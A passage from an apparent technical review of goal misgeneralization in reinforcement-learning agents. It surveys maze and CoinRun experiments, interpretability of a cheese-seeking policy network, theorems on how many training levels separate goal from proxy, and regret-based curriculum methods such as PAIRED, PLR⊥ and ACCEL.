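Ramanauskas and Şimşek inferred the importance of colour grids from agents they had already trained, whereas Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately changed the input. In one of their mazes, the intended goal is a piece of cheese and the proxy is a dish that is usually in the same place. When they encoded the dish's position in more of the network's input channels, agents trained by domain randomization (on levels drawn from a fixed distribution) became more prone to pursue the dish.

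The extra channels repeated a position the network already received, so they added no new information. Their effect probably comes from each copy of the dish having its own connections to the rest of the network. When pursuing the dish brings reward, training adjusts all of these connections at once, and the network's response to the dish grows faster than its response to the cheese.

This is the most direct evidence that an easily detected feature makes a successful proxy. It also means that the way designers encode an observation can influence an agent's goal even when the reward function is correct. The theorems in the same paper leave this influence out. Abdel Sadek and colleagues chose to prove when goal misgeneralization is possible, rather than model which goal the inductive bias would select.

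### How earlier training affects later goals

Developers often train a network on one task and then another, so an agent's starting weights need not be random. Brown and Young studied how the first goal affects the second. They combined three colours and four shapes to make 12 objects, and trained one agent to find each object in generated 8-by-8 mazes. They then trained copies of these agents on a second object, which was either red or black. This gave them 96 two-stage agents in addition to the original 12. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

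The scores that they fitted to each agent's choices were Elo scores, from the rating system used in chess. If V is an object's score, the probability that the agent reaches object A before object B is

P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

A difference of 400 points between two objects' scores corresponds to odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the higher-scoring one. Averaging the scores of all red objects gives a score for red, and the same works for any other colour or shape. The scores also count reaching neither object as an option, so a high score means that the agent tends to pursue the object.

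On average, shape influenced these agents more than colour did, the reverse of the preference in Maze II. But this varied between objects, as the agent trained on a red cross mainly sought crosses, while the agent trained on a red diamond mainly sought red things. Black had the least influence of any colour or shape. The maze walls were also black, so the colour was little help in finding the goal, and agents trained on black objects generalized by shape.

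The disagreement with Maze II has several possible causes. Each cell of Brown and Young's mazes was 16 pixels wide, enough to show a crude shape, whereas a cell in the largest Procgen mazes is only 2 or 3 pixels wide. The two groups also used different networks and colours. Both results are compatible with the broader idea that agents learn whatever feature their network can most easily use to find the goal, but neither supports a general rule that agents prefer colour or shape.

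Earlier training affected the two-stage agents in three ways. They continued to value features that had appeared only in the first goal. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued it more than they would have if it had appeared only in the second goal. These agents also valued the second goal's new feature much less than agents whose two goals shared no features.

Brown and Young reproduce these effects with a model they call latent policy gradients. It gives each feature a value and treats the value of an object as the sum of its features' values. Training on an object raises the values of its features until their sum reaches a fixed target. A simplified example, in which every feature is equally easy to learn and the target is 2, shows how this works:

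| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| red diamond only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

After training on the red diamond, the agent already assigns a red cross a value of 1 because it is red. The value must rise by only 1 more to reach the target, and red and cross share that increase equally. The cross therefore gains half of what it would have gained without the earlier training, while the diamond keeps its value because nothing in the second stage reduces it. A similar effect occurs in animal conditioning, where an animal learns little about a new signal if a familiar one already predicts the reward.

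Reversing the order swaps the values of diamond and cross. If the goals share no feature, as with a blue diamond and a red cross, all four features end at 1 in either order. Brown and Young found the same pattern in trained agents, where order had strong effects only when the goals shared a feature.

The full model also allows some features to be easier to learn than others and training on one feature to change the value of another. Brown and Young fitted it to 298 agents, including some that had trained with an irrelevant second object in the maze. They measured its error as the divergence between the predicted and observed choices. The error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for guessing at random and 0.204 for a version that used only the last stage of training. A version given both goals but not their order scored 0.153. Earlier training therefore matters, but the order of the goals either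 explains little of the difference between agents or has effects that the model doesn't yet capture well.

Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the seed alone can change an agent's preferences, so the profile of any one agent in this study may be partly due to chance. Averages over many agents are more reliable. All the agents used the same type of network and algorithm, so the ranking of features may not apply to other networks or algorithms.

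### Whether the maze agent had learned about the cheese

An agent that runs past its intended goal may have failed to learn about it, or may have learned about it and still gone elsewhere. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese appeared at random within the top-right 5-by-5 squares of the maze. The researchers tested the network with cheese outside that area, in 5,239 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner diverged at some point.

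The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. In the others it usually headed for the top-right corner, though it sometimes reached neither. A statistical model predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of cases, compared with 71.4% for always predicting the cheese. The model used three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and both the straight-line distance and the number of steps from the cheese to the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged. The agent was more likely to pursue cheese that was nearby.

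The straight-line distance to the cheese helps predict whether the agent pursues it, even though the agent has to walk around walls. Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing cheese nearby triggers the pursuit. They are more confident that the number of steps matters, although leaving either distance out of the model reduced its accuracy by a similar amount, to 81.7% without the straight-line distance and 81.9% without the number of steps.

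The researchers then looked for where the network, which has 3.5 million parameters, represents the cheese's position. About halfway through, the network represents the maze as 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers called activations. When the researchers moved the cheese, the high activations in 11 of these channels moved with it.

A channel can track the cheese without affecting what the agent does, so the researchers also tested whether the 11 channels influence its actions. They ran the network on a second maze and copied the channels' values into its run on the first. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, copying them from a maze with cheese in the same place should change nothing, and copying them from a maze with cheese in a different place should make the agent act as if the cheese had moved. Over 200 mazes, the most likely action at the point where the routes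 diverged changed in 40% of cases when the cheese positions differed and in 11% when they matched. The channels mostly convey the cheese's position, but the 11% means they also carry other information.

The researchers could also often send the agent to a chosen part of the maze by raising the single matching activation, out of 32,768 at that stage of the network. This worked less well for places far from the usual route to the corner, and moving the real cheese worked better than any edit. The network must therefore have ways of tracking the cheese besides the 11 channels.

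In another intervention, Mini and colleagues subtracted the network's activations for a maze without cheese from its activations for the same maze with cheese. When they removed this difference from a running network, the agent became much less likely to turn towards the cheese and often behaved as if there were none. Adding the difference on top of the normal activations had no effect. They computed a similar difference for the top-right corner. Adding it drew the agent towards the corner, but subtracting it did not weaken the attraction. They had therefore found much of the mechanism behind the intended goal of reaching the cheese, but no way to switch off the proxy goal of reaching the corner.

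The network therefore represented the cheese even though the agent often ignored it, and this representation influenced the agent's actions. Whether this agent misgeneralized in a given maze depended on which of two goals prevailed. It is less clear whether the same is true of the agent from Maze I, whose cheese was always in exactly the same corner during training. Mini and colleagues studied an agent trained with cheese placed at varying points within a small region, so running to the exact corner did not always earn the reward and locating the cheese had some benefit. Mini and colleagues left out the networks trained with cheese in the top-right square or 2-by-2 squares because those networks did not pursue cheese outside the top-right region.

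## How many training levels must separate the goal from the proxy

An agent trained on varied levels gains the skills it must have before it can misgeneralize its goal. It can also learn which goal to pursue if the levels vary in a way that separates the goal from the proxy. The usual variety in Procgen levels does not separate the two, and Langosco and colleagues conclude that "diversity of a different sort is needed". In CoinRun, this meant varying the position of the coin.

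A designer who notices that the coin is always at the right-hand end can move it in every level. A generator that only occasionally separates the coin from the end, perhaps without anyone knowing, is harder to deal with. An agent trained on such levels gets some evidence about the intended goal, but it may not be enough.

### Strong evidence, weak incentive

An observer who watches the agent play an ordinary CoinRun level learns nothing about whether the game rewards touching coins or reaching the right-hand end, because both rules predict the same reward. By Bayes' rule, each such level multiplies the observer's odds between the two rules by 1, so even 100,000 levels leave the odds unchanged.

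If the generator places the coin at random in 2% of the levels, the set contains about 2,000 such levels. Somewhat fewer are informative, because some of the coins will land at the right-hand end anyway, or in a spot that every run to the right passes through. The observer needs far fewer. Suppose the agent runs past a coin, reaches the end and gets no reward. If the observer allows a 1% chance that a game that rewards reaching the end would fail to do so, this level multiplies the odds in favour of coins by 100, and two such levels multiply them by 10,000.

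PPO updates the agent based on the return averaged over the levels it has just played, rather than by comparing hypotheses in this way. An agent that always runs right still collects the full reward in 98% of the levels. The remaining 2% reduce its average return by at most 2%, and by less in practice because it touches some of the coins by accident. A distinguishing level can therefore be nearly conclusive evidence but still give the agent little incentive to change.

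### A theorem about rare distinguishing levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues turn this reasoning into a theorem. They consider an agent that trains on one distribution of levels and then faces another in deployment. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of the training distribution and a larger share β of the deployment distribution, and all other levels are non-distinguishing. Some proxy-optimal policy has a loss above the threshold C in every distinguishing level. The researchers call this change a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, and they are mainly interested in cases where α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. Training on ordinary CoinRun and then testing with randomly placed coins is such a case, with α = 0.

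The theorem also needs a way to describe imperfect training. No real training run finds exactly the best policy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume only that it ends with some policy whose average return in training is within a small amount ε of the best possible. They scale the rewards so that every return lies between 0 and 1. Write V(π, Train) for the average intended return of a policy π over the training levels, V*(Train) for the highest average that any policy can achieve there, and likewise for deployment. Theorem 1 then states that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and satisfies both

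V(π, Train) ≥ V*(Train) − ε

V(π, Deploy) < V*(Deploy) − βC

The policy performs well enough that training could produce it, but it fails in deployment. The proof constructs this policy in three steps.

1. For each distinguishing level, choose a way of playing that is optimal for the proxy goal and loses more than C of the intended return. The definition of a distinguishing level ensures that one exists. For every other level, choose any way of playing that is optimal for the proxy. Combine these choices into a single policy, which is possible because the theorem assumes that the agent can observe which level it is in.
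2. Add up the losses in training. In non-distinguishing levels the policy loses nothing, because whatever is optimal for the proxy there is also optimal for the intended goal. In distinguishing levels it loses at most 1, the whole range of possible returns. Its average loss is therefore at most (1 − α) × 0 + α × 1 = α, and α is no larger than ε.
3. Add up the losses in deployment. The policy again loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels, but it loses more than C in each of the others. Its average loss is therefore greater than (1 − β) × 0 + β × C = βC.

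Suppose α = ε = 0.01, β = 1 and C = 0.8. One in a hundred training levels is distinguishing, and every deployment level is. The policy loses at most 0.01 on average in training, so if the best possible training average is 0.95, it scores at least 0.94. In deployment it loses more than 0.8, and since no return can exceed 1, it scores below 0.2. A designer who looked only at the training scores would see a difference of at most 0.01, which is easy to mistake for noise.

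A loss of 0.8 is realistic for the mazes the researchers used to test their theory. Reaching the cheese gives a reward of 1, discounted by a factor of 0.999 per step, and an episode lasts at most 128 steps. Even the slowest success is therefore worth about 0.88, while a mouse that waits in an empty corner gets 0.

### What the theorem leaves open

Theorem 1 shows only that a bad outcome is possible. A policy that always pursues the intended goal achieves the best training return, so it is also within ε of the best. Both policies are acceptable results of training, and which one a network learns depends on inductive bias, which the theorem does not cover.

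The theorem also doesn't imply that an agent is safe once α exceeds ε, because the second step of the proof assumes the largest possible loss in every distinguishing level. An agent that runs right but still catches half the coins by luck loses only half as much, so its training return can stay within ε of the best with twice as many distinguishing levels.

If a fraction α of the training levels distinguish the goal from the proxy, a policy that loses more than C in each of those levels loses more than αC on average in training. Once αC reaches ε, that policy is no longer within ε of the best. With ε = 0.01 and C = 0.8, this happens at α = 0.0125, or 1.25% of the levels.

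But an agent may fail in only some of them. With α = 0.1 and the same ε, a policy could earn no reward in a tenth of the distinguishing levels and play the rest perfectly, because 0.1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.01. Adding distinguishing levels can therefore reduce the situations in which an agent pursues the proxy without eliminating them. Applying this to a real agent would require knowing ε, which depends on the task, the network and the length of training, so the share of distinguishing levels that prevents the failure in a given game has to be measured experimentally.

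### Coins in other places

The earliest of these experiments used CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents, varying how often the coin was placed randomly in the training levels, then tested them all with the coin always placed randomly. They counted how often each agent missed the coin and went to the end of the level. On the training levels, they also counted how often it died or got stuck. The second count is useful because an agent that dies more often will also run past fewer coins, which would look like an improvement if the researchers counted only the runs that reached the end of the level.

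When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in only 2% of the training levels, the agents were much more likely to go for it in the test. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite this result as showing that 2% prevents goal misgeneralization in CoinRun. That is slightly too strong, because larger shares helped further. Langosco and colleagues did not try any share between 0 and 2%, so the smallest share that helps in CoinRun is unknown.

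Shah and colleagues moved the coin a short distance in many training levels, rather than anywhere in a few. They picked a random horizontal position within a section at the right of the level and dropped the coin until it landed on something solid. An agent trained with coins in the rightmost 20% of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in the level. The researchers describe this as mild diversity, which is true of how far the coin moved but not of how often. They chose positions in steps of 10% of the level's length, so a coin in the rightmost 20% could be at 80%, 90% or 100%. About two thirds of the training levels therefore had the coin short of the end, far more than the 2% that Langosco and colleagues used.

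An agent trained only on levels with the coin in the last fifth could have learned to run to the last fifth and only then head for the coin. That proxy would have earned full reward throughout training, so every training level was non-distinguishing for it. One likely reason the agent learned to look for coins near the start as well is that a CoinRun character has to cross the whole level anyway. A network that has learned to steer towards a nearby coin can do so without tracking how far along the level it is, and restricting the response to the last fifth would take additional learning that brings no reward.

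### Cheese near the corner

The same kind of variation worked much less well in mazes. In Maze I, the cheese had a fixed spot in the top-right corner. Langosco and colleagues enlarged that spot to a square region with sides from 1 to 16 and placed the cheese at random inside it. They tested the agents with cheese anywhere in the maze. The agents did better as the region grew, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The researchers were somewhat surprised that the agents still went for the corner once doing so no longer guaranteed a reward.

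This can be reconciled with CoinRun because the mouse has a better proxy than "go to the corner and stay there". It can go to the corner region and look for the cheese on arrival. Even a small region makes most levels distinguish the goal from the simpler proxy. For example, in a region of 5 by 5 squares, the cheese would miss the exact corner in more than nine levels out of ten, even if walls filled half the squares. But if the cheese is close to the corner, looking for it on arrival adds only a few steps, and with a discount factor of 0.999 a detour of four steps reduces the return by about 0.4%. Moving the cheese a short way therefore gives the mouse a reason to recognize cheese but hardly any reason to look for it from the start.

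Following this proxy also hurts test performance more in a maze than in CoinRun. The route to the corner may branch off well before the cheese, whereas a character running right passes every coin in the level. The network that Mini and colleagues examined, which was trained with a 5-by-5 region, fits this explanation, since it was more likely to pursue cheese that was nearby.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also varied the size of the region, in a remake of Maze I called Cheese in the Corner, where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. Their design differed in that only some levels drew the cheese's position from the region, while the rest kept it in the corner. They tested regions from a single square up to the whole 13-by-13 maze. Agents trained by domain randomization got a low return at every size.

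These agents failed mainly because too small a share of levels had the cheese outside the corner. The narrow range of positions can't have been the main cause, since they failed even when the region covered the whole maze. A wide range helps little if the agent rarely encounters it. In Maze I, every level drew the cheese's position from the region, so enlarging the region changed most of what the agent experienced.

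### Mixtures from 0.001% to 10%

To find out how large the share of distinguishing levels has to be, Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied this share, α, in three games: Cheese in the Corner, Cheese on a Dish (the maze in which the dish is the proxy) and their own version of Keys and Chests, where the usual levels have 3 keys and 10 chests and the distinguishing ones have 10 keys and 3 chests. For each game, they wrote separate generators for the usual and distinguishing levels and drew a fixed share of the training levels from the latter. The shares ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. After training, they measured each agent's average return on 256 distinguishing levels.

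In Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, agents trained with domain randomization pursued the proxy unless at least about 10% of training levels separated it from the goal. In Cheese on a Dish, 1% was enough to prevent this.

The researchers ran 256 mazes in parallel and replaced the whole batch after every 128 steps, when they updated the network. If each maze in a batch is a separate level, a run of 200 million steps uses about 1.56 million levels. The middle columns of the table are calculated from this total.

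| Share of distinguishing levels | Frequency in training | Total in the run | Cheese in the Corner | Cheese on a Dish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | one in about 390 updates | 16 | fails | fails |
| 0.01% | one in about 39 updates | 160 | fails | fails |
| 0.1% | one in about 4 updates | 1,600 | fails | fails |
| 1% | 2 or 3 per update | 16,000 | fails | holds |
| 10% | about 26 per update | 160,000 | holds | holds |

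In Cheese in the Corner, agents ran to an empty corner even after training on about 16,000 levels in which doing so earned nothing. The CoinRun agents improved greatly with only about 2,000 levels with random coins. Part of the difference comes from repetition, because the CoinRun agents played the same 100,000 levels repeatedly while the maze agents kept getting new ones. The amounts are much closer in time steps, since 2% of the CoinRun training is about 4 million steps and 1% of the maze training is about 2 million. The number of levels that separate the goal from the proxy is therefore a poor guide without knowing how often the agent played each one.

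The low returns could have had another cause, such as agents being unable to find their way when the cheese is somewhere unusual. The researchers checked this by measuring performance on ordinary levels, which was high, and by scoring the agents on the proxy in the distinguishing levels. As return under the intended goal fell, return under the proxy rose, because the mice were still finding their way to the corner or the dish. Keys and Chests has no proxy score as clear as these, so the researchers counted the keys in the mouse's inventory instead. A distinguishing level has only three chests, so a mouse that carries more than three keys has probably given keys too much priority.

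In Keys and Chests, agents trained only on distinguishing levels, which have many keys and few chests, did badly on the usual levels, where keys are scarce. A larger share of distinguishing levels is therefore not always better, since an agent also needs practice on the usual ones.

The stated shares of distinguishing levels are slightly too high, because the generators place walls at random and sometimes cut the mouse off from the cheese. No policy can earn reward in such a level, so training on it doesn't teach the agent to prefer the cheese to the corner. In Cheese in the Corner, about 7% of the levels from the distinguishing generator are unsolvable, so a nominal 10% share is really about 9.3%. Some of the test levels are also unsolvable, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare each return with that of agents trained entirely on distinguishing levels instead of with a perfect score.

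An average also doesn't show where an agent fails. For Cheese in the Corner, the researchers tested one trained agent from each setting in 122 copies of the same maze, with the cheese in a different place each time. The agents generally found the cheese in more places as the share of distinguishing levels rose, but some still missed it in certain places. This matches the arithmetic above, in which training tolerates misgeneralization in some distinguishing levels but not in all of them.

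### Training for longer

According to Theorem 1, longer training should help because it brings the agent closer to the best possible return and so reduces ε. A policy that ignores the cheese in one level out of a thousand might be close enough to the best return for a short training run but not for a long one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in Cheese on a Dish, the game in which domain randomization had worked best. They extended training from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion, with three random seeds, and evaluated the agents every 100 million steps.

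When 0.1% of the training levels distinguished the goal from the proxy, the agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish. With smaller shares, further training helped less and less, and even after 1,500 million steps the agents did not match what most of the regret-based methods achieved within 200 million.

It is tempting to conclude that below a certain share no amount of training will help. The results do not go that far, as a count of the time steps spent in distinguishing levels shows:

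| Share | Length of training | Steps in distinguishing levels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 million | 2 million | holds |
| 0.1% | 200 million | 200,000 | fails |
| 0.1% | 1,500 million | 1.5 million | recovers |
| 0.01% | 1,500 million | 150,000 | little improvement |

The longest run at 0.01% gave the agent less experience of distinguishing levels than the short run at 0.1%, which also failed. All four results fit a simple rule that the agent needs somewhere between 200,000 and 1.5 million steps in such levels, however thinly they are spread. They also fit a real barrier at low shares, because the many ordinary levels keep rewarding the agent for going to the dish. A run of 15 billion steps at 0.01% would help to distinguish these explanations. At the speed the researchers report for their shorter runs (about 40 minutes for 200 million steps), it would take about 50 hours on one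 graphics processor. That is feasible for a single test in a small maze, but the same tenfold or hundredfold increase would be impractical for a large system.

### Separating goals within an episode

An agent can also meet situations that distinguish the goal from the proxy partway through an episode, and the share of levels is then the wrong measure. This happened in Monster Gridworld, where shields are useful only while there are monsters. Shah and colleagues trained separate agents on episodes of 25, 100 and 200 steps, then tested all of them for 200 steps and averaged the results over 100 episodes. No agent trained on a mixture of lengths, so the experiment measures the effect of longer episodes, not of varied episode lengths.

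The agent trained on 100 steps behaved almost identically to the one trained on 200. Once the monsters were gone, both picked up shields at about the same rate as an agent that moves at random, which suggests that they no longer sought them. The agent trained on 25 steps kept gathering the useless shields, so the experiment shows only that the number of steps needed is more than 25 and at most 100.

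Shah and colleagues attribute the improvement to more diverse training. The added diversity came from longer episodes, with no change to the level generator. Trained agents often destroy all the monsters within about 25 steps, so a 100-step episode can contain a long period in which apples are still valuable but shields are worthless. A 25-step episode usually ends before this period begins. The agent therefore creates the situations that separate the goal from the proxy, and does so only after it has become skilled enough to destroy the monsters. A designer who inspected the starting positions of these levels, or watched an untrained agent play them, would have underestimated how much agents could learn from the longer episodes.

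### Why the thresholds differ between games

No single threshold applies everywhere, and the clearest evidence is the effect of giving the dish extra input channels. The 1% threshold in Cheese on a Dish comes from agents that received the dish's position in six channels and the cheese's in one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues used one channel for each, with the same rewards and mazes, domain randomization became fairly robust even with small shares of distinguishing levels.

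Encoding doesn't explain why the threshold was higher in Cheese in the Corner, where nothing receives extra channels. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that a mouse trained to find a dish has to learn to follow an object around the maze. The cheese is usually in the same place as the dish, so the mouse gets plenty of practice at responding to both, and may then need only a few levels to learn which one matters. The corner never moves, so a mouse can reach it without using the cheese's position. It would then have to learn to follow the cheese almost from scratch, using only the rare levels where the cheese is elsewhere.

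Distinguishing levels also differ in how much reward the agent loses by following the proxy. In Cheese in the Corner, a mouse that waits in the wrong corner loses all of it, whereas in Keys and Chests, an agent that gathers too many keys may only open the same three chests a little later and lose little reward. Both thresholds were around 10%, although the weaker incentive to learn the goal in Keys and Chests should require a larger share of distinguishing levels. The researchers trained the Keys and Chests agents for twice as long, 400 million steps instead of 200 million, which may have compensated for this.

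Failed episodes can also last longer than successful ones. A CoinRun episode ends when the character touches the coin, but a character that has run past it may stand at the end of the level until time runs out. If missing the coin made an episode ten times as long, 2% of the episodes would take up about 17% of the time steps the agent trains on. In Cheese on a Dish, reaching the dish ends the episode, so this does not happen, and the same percentage of episodes can therefore mean different amounts of training in the two games.

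Someone could still measure the threshold for a particular game, network and training budget, but they would have to know the proxy and be able to generate levels that separate it from the intended goal. They could then just add more of those levels to the training set. The improvements in CoinRun came from doing this after researchers had identified the proxy. Shah and colleagues mention training the agent that followed a misleading partner bot with a wider range of partners, which also depends on knowing the proxy. They regard anticipating all the relevant kinds of variety before deployment as the core difficulty of this approach. If nobody has thought of the proxy, α might be 10% or 0.001%, and the designer could not tell which by counting levels.

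## Training on the levels with the highest regret: the method and its guarantee

An agent that pursues a proxy in a distinguishing level earns less than it could have, and a program can look for this shortfall even if nobody knows the proxy. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, proposed training agents on levels found this way so that they would cope better with unfamiliar ones. In unsupervised environment design (UED), the developer specifies what can vary, such as the positions of walls, and an automatic adversary keeps choosing new levels in response to what the agent can and can't do. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later applied the idea to goal misgeneralization.

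### Regret in a maze

Regret is the difference between the best expected return that any policy could achieve in a level and the expected return of the current policy:

regret(π, θ) = V*(θ) − V(π, θ)

In Cheese in the Corner, the best return in a level is 0.999^(d−1), where d is the number of steps on the shortest path to the cheese. If the cheese is 20 steps away, the best return is 0.999^19, or about 0.98. The table shows what happens to a mouse that always takes the shortest route to the top-left corner and stays there.

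| Position of the cheese (20 steps away if reachable) | Best return | Return of the mouse | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| in the corner | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| on the mouse's route to the corner | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| away from that route | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |
| behind walls, out of reach | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary that selects high-regret levels will therefore select those where the cheese is reachable but off the mouse's route, which are distinguishing levels. It needs the intended reward function and an estimate of the best possible return, but no information about corners. If the mouse had learned to follow a dish instead, the same rule would select levels with the dish and the cheese in different places.

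High regret does not show why the agent failed. A mouse that gets lost on the way to the cheese also has a regret of 0.98, so early in training the adversary will select many levels that are simply difficult. As the mouse gets better at finding its way, levels in which it goes to the wrong place should make up a larger share of the high-regret levels.

Selecting levels this way also changes the agent's incentive. If 1% of the training levels are like the third row of the table, running to the corner lowers the mouse's average return by 0.0098 under domain randomization. If the adversary selects only such levels, running to the corner lowers it by 0.98, a hundred times as much.

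The corresponding objective, minimax expected regret, is to find the policy whose expected regret is smallest on whatever distribution of levels is worst for that policy. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed this rule in 1951 for decisions where nobody can assign probabilities to the possible situations. Dennis and colleagues point out that other training methods correspond to older rules for such decisions. Domain randomization with uniform sampling follows Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats all possibilities as equally likely, while training to maximize the lowest possible return follows Abraham Wald's maximin rule.

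### PAIRED: a second agent as the yardstick

Regret depends on the best possible return, which is usually unknown, so Dennis and colleagues substitute the return of a rival agent called the antagonist. Their algorithm, Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED), trains the antagonist alongside two other networks: the protagonist, which is the agent the designer wants, and an adversary that builds levels. Each round has four steps.

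1. The adversary builds a level, for example by placing walls in an empty maze.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play several episodes in it.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's highest return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the protagonist to reduce this number, and the antagonist and the adversary to increase it.

If the adversary builds an unsolvable maze, both agents score 0, so the adversary gets no reward. Its reward is highest on levels that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't, so it has to build harder levels as the protagonist improves.

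The adversary is difficult to train because it may place dozens of walls before it receives any reward. Its estimate of regret can also be misleading. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) tested PAIRED in a car-racing game and found that the adversary exploited the antagonist's particular strengths. The tracks became simpler over time, and the protagonist eventually drove badly even on easy ones.

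PAIRED can also fail to detect goal misgeneralization. If the protagonist and the antagonist have both learned to run to the corner, both miss the cheese, and the estimated regret is zero. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that two agents that differ only in random seed can learn different goals, but PAIRED does not ensure that they will.

### PLR⊥: keeping the worst levels

Jiang and colleagues found that an adversary does not have to learn to build levels. In robust prioritized level replay (PLR⊥), an ordinary random generator supplies the levels, and the adversary is a procedure that maintains a list, called a buffer, of those with the highest estimated regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a buffer of 4,096 levels and processed 256 levels at a time. In each cycle, the algorithm randomly chooses one of two operations:

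- **Generate (about two thirds of cycles).** The algorithm draws new levels from the training distribution and has the current policy play them without learning from them. It then estimates the policy's regret in each level and moves those with high estimates into the buffer, where they replace levels with lower ones.
- **Replay (about one third of cycles).** The algorithm draws levels from the buffer, has the policy play them, updates the policy with PPO and revises the regret estimates.

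Levels with higher estimated regret are more likely to be replayed. According to *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022), the algorithm also accounts for the age of each estimate. An old estimate describes an earlier version of the policy, which may have done better or worse in that level than the current one.

It may seem wasteful to play new levels without learning from them, and the original version of prioritized level replay did train on them. Jiang and colleagues dropped those updates for a theoretical reason. Suppose a fraction p of the training comes from an adversary that maximizes regret and the rest from random levels, and that training reaches an equilibrium. They prove that the policy's worst-case regret is then within

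2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p)

of the lowest achievable, where B⁺ and B⁻ are the highest and lowest possible returns. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and a third of the training comes from the adversary, this margin is about 1.33. Regret can't exceed 1, so the result guarantees nothing. If the policy trains only on replayed levels, p is 1 and the margin disappears. The same change makes sense for goal misgeneralization, because new levels come from the usual distribution, where nearly all of them reward the proxy.

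A buffer can compensate for a shortage of distinguishing levels. A run with 200 million training steps has about 6,100 replay cycles and 12,200 generate cycles, so PLR⊥ evaluates roughly 3.1 million new levels. If 0.01% of them are distinguishing, that is about 310 levels, few enough to fit in the buffer together. Under domain randomization, the agent would meet about 160 such levels and lose each one when the next batch arrived. With PLR⊥, it can play the same ones repeatedly until its regret falls, provided the algorithm identifies them as high-regret. The extra episodes slow training. In the cheese mazes, Abdel Sadek and colleagues needed about 80 minutes per run with regret-based methods, twice as long as with domain randomization.

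### ACCEL: editing the worst levels

PLR⊥ has to wait for its generator to produce a useful level, which becomes less likely as the number of possible levels grows. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, address this with Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels (ACCEL). It works like PLR⊥ but adds a step after each replay:

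1. Make a few small random changes to the levels the agent has just played.
2. Have the current policy play the changed levels without learning from them.
3. Estimate its regret, and add the levels with high estimates to the buffer.

This assumes that similar levels have similar regret, so that one high-regret level leads to many others. In their maze experiments, Parker-Holder and colleagues started from empty rooms and let the edits add or remove walls and move the goal. The mazes in the buffer became steadily more complicated as the agent improved. However, the search is still undirected. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) points out that both PLR⊥ and ACCEL depend on random levels, and that ACCEL also changes them at random.

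How ACCEL's edits affect proxy goals depends on what they can change. Abdel Sadek and colleagues made 12 edits to each level. In the main version for Cheese in the Corner, each edit adds a wall, removes one or moves the mouse's starting position, and none moves the cheese. Edited copies therefore keep the cheese where it was, so one rare level with cheese outside the corner can lead to copies that fill much of the buffer. But these edits can't turn a level with cheese in the corner into a distinguishing one, so ACCEL still needs the generator to supply the first example. The researchers also tested versions whose edits could move the cheese.

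### Estimating the best possible return

PLR⊥ and ACCEL have no antagonist, so they need another way to estimate regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare two estimators. Both subtract the current policy's average return in a level from a figure for the best return in that level.

The max-latest estimator estimates regret as the agent's highest return in that level during training minus its latest return. It works in any game, but only after the agent has had some success in the level. If the cheese is 20 steps away and the mouse always runs to an empty corner, its highest and latest returns are both 0, so its estimated regret is 0, although its true regret is 0.98. If it had once reached the cheese by chance after 60 steps, its highest return would be about 0.94, and so would its estimated regret for as long as it kept failing. The estimator can therefore miss the levels in which the agent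 pursues the proxy most consistently.

The oracle-latest estimator uses the exact best return, which a separate program computes. In the cheese mazes, the program finds the shortest path from the mouse to the cheese. In Keys and Chests, it compares 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests. Such a program can exist only for games that someone already knows how to solve, and a designer who had one could also use it to show the agent what to do. The researchers included this estimator to simulate better ones than those now available.

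Jiang and colleagues used two estimators that rely on the critic's predictions. One averages only the cases in which the outcome was better than the critic predicted, and they describe it as highly biased because it depends on the agent's current policy. The other, MaxMC, subtracts the critic's prediction from the highest return so far. Relying on the critic could go wrong if it has learned the proxy too. The CoinRun critic predicted high reward near the end wall whether or not a coin was there, and a maze critic that treated corners the same way would make regret look too small in levels where the reward is elsewhere. The max-latest estimator avoids this problem by subtracting the return the agent actually earned.

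### Theorem 2

With a perfect adversary and nearly perfect training, minimizing the worst-case regret rules out goal misgeneralization. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this as Theorem 2. Let the worst-case regret of a policy be its highest expected regret on any distribution over the available levels. The theorem says that if a policy π has a worst-case regret within ε of the smallest possible, then

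V(π, Deploy) ≥ V*(Deploy) − ε

for every deployment distribution over those levels. The proof has four steps.

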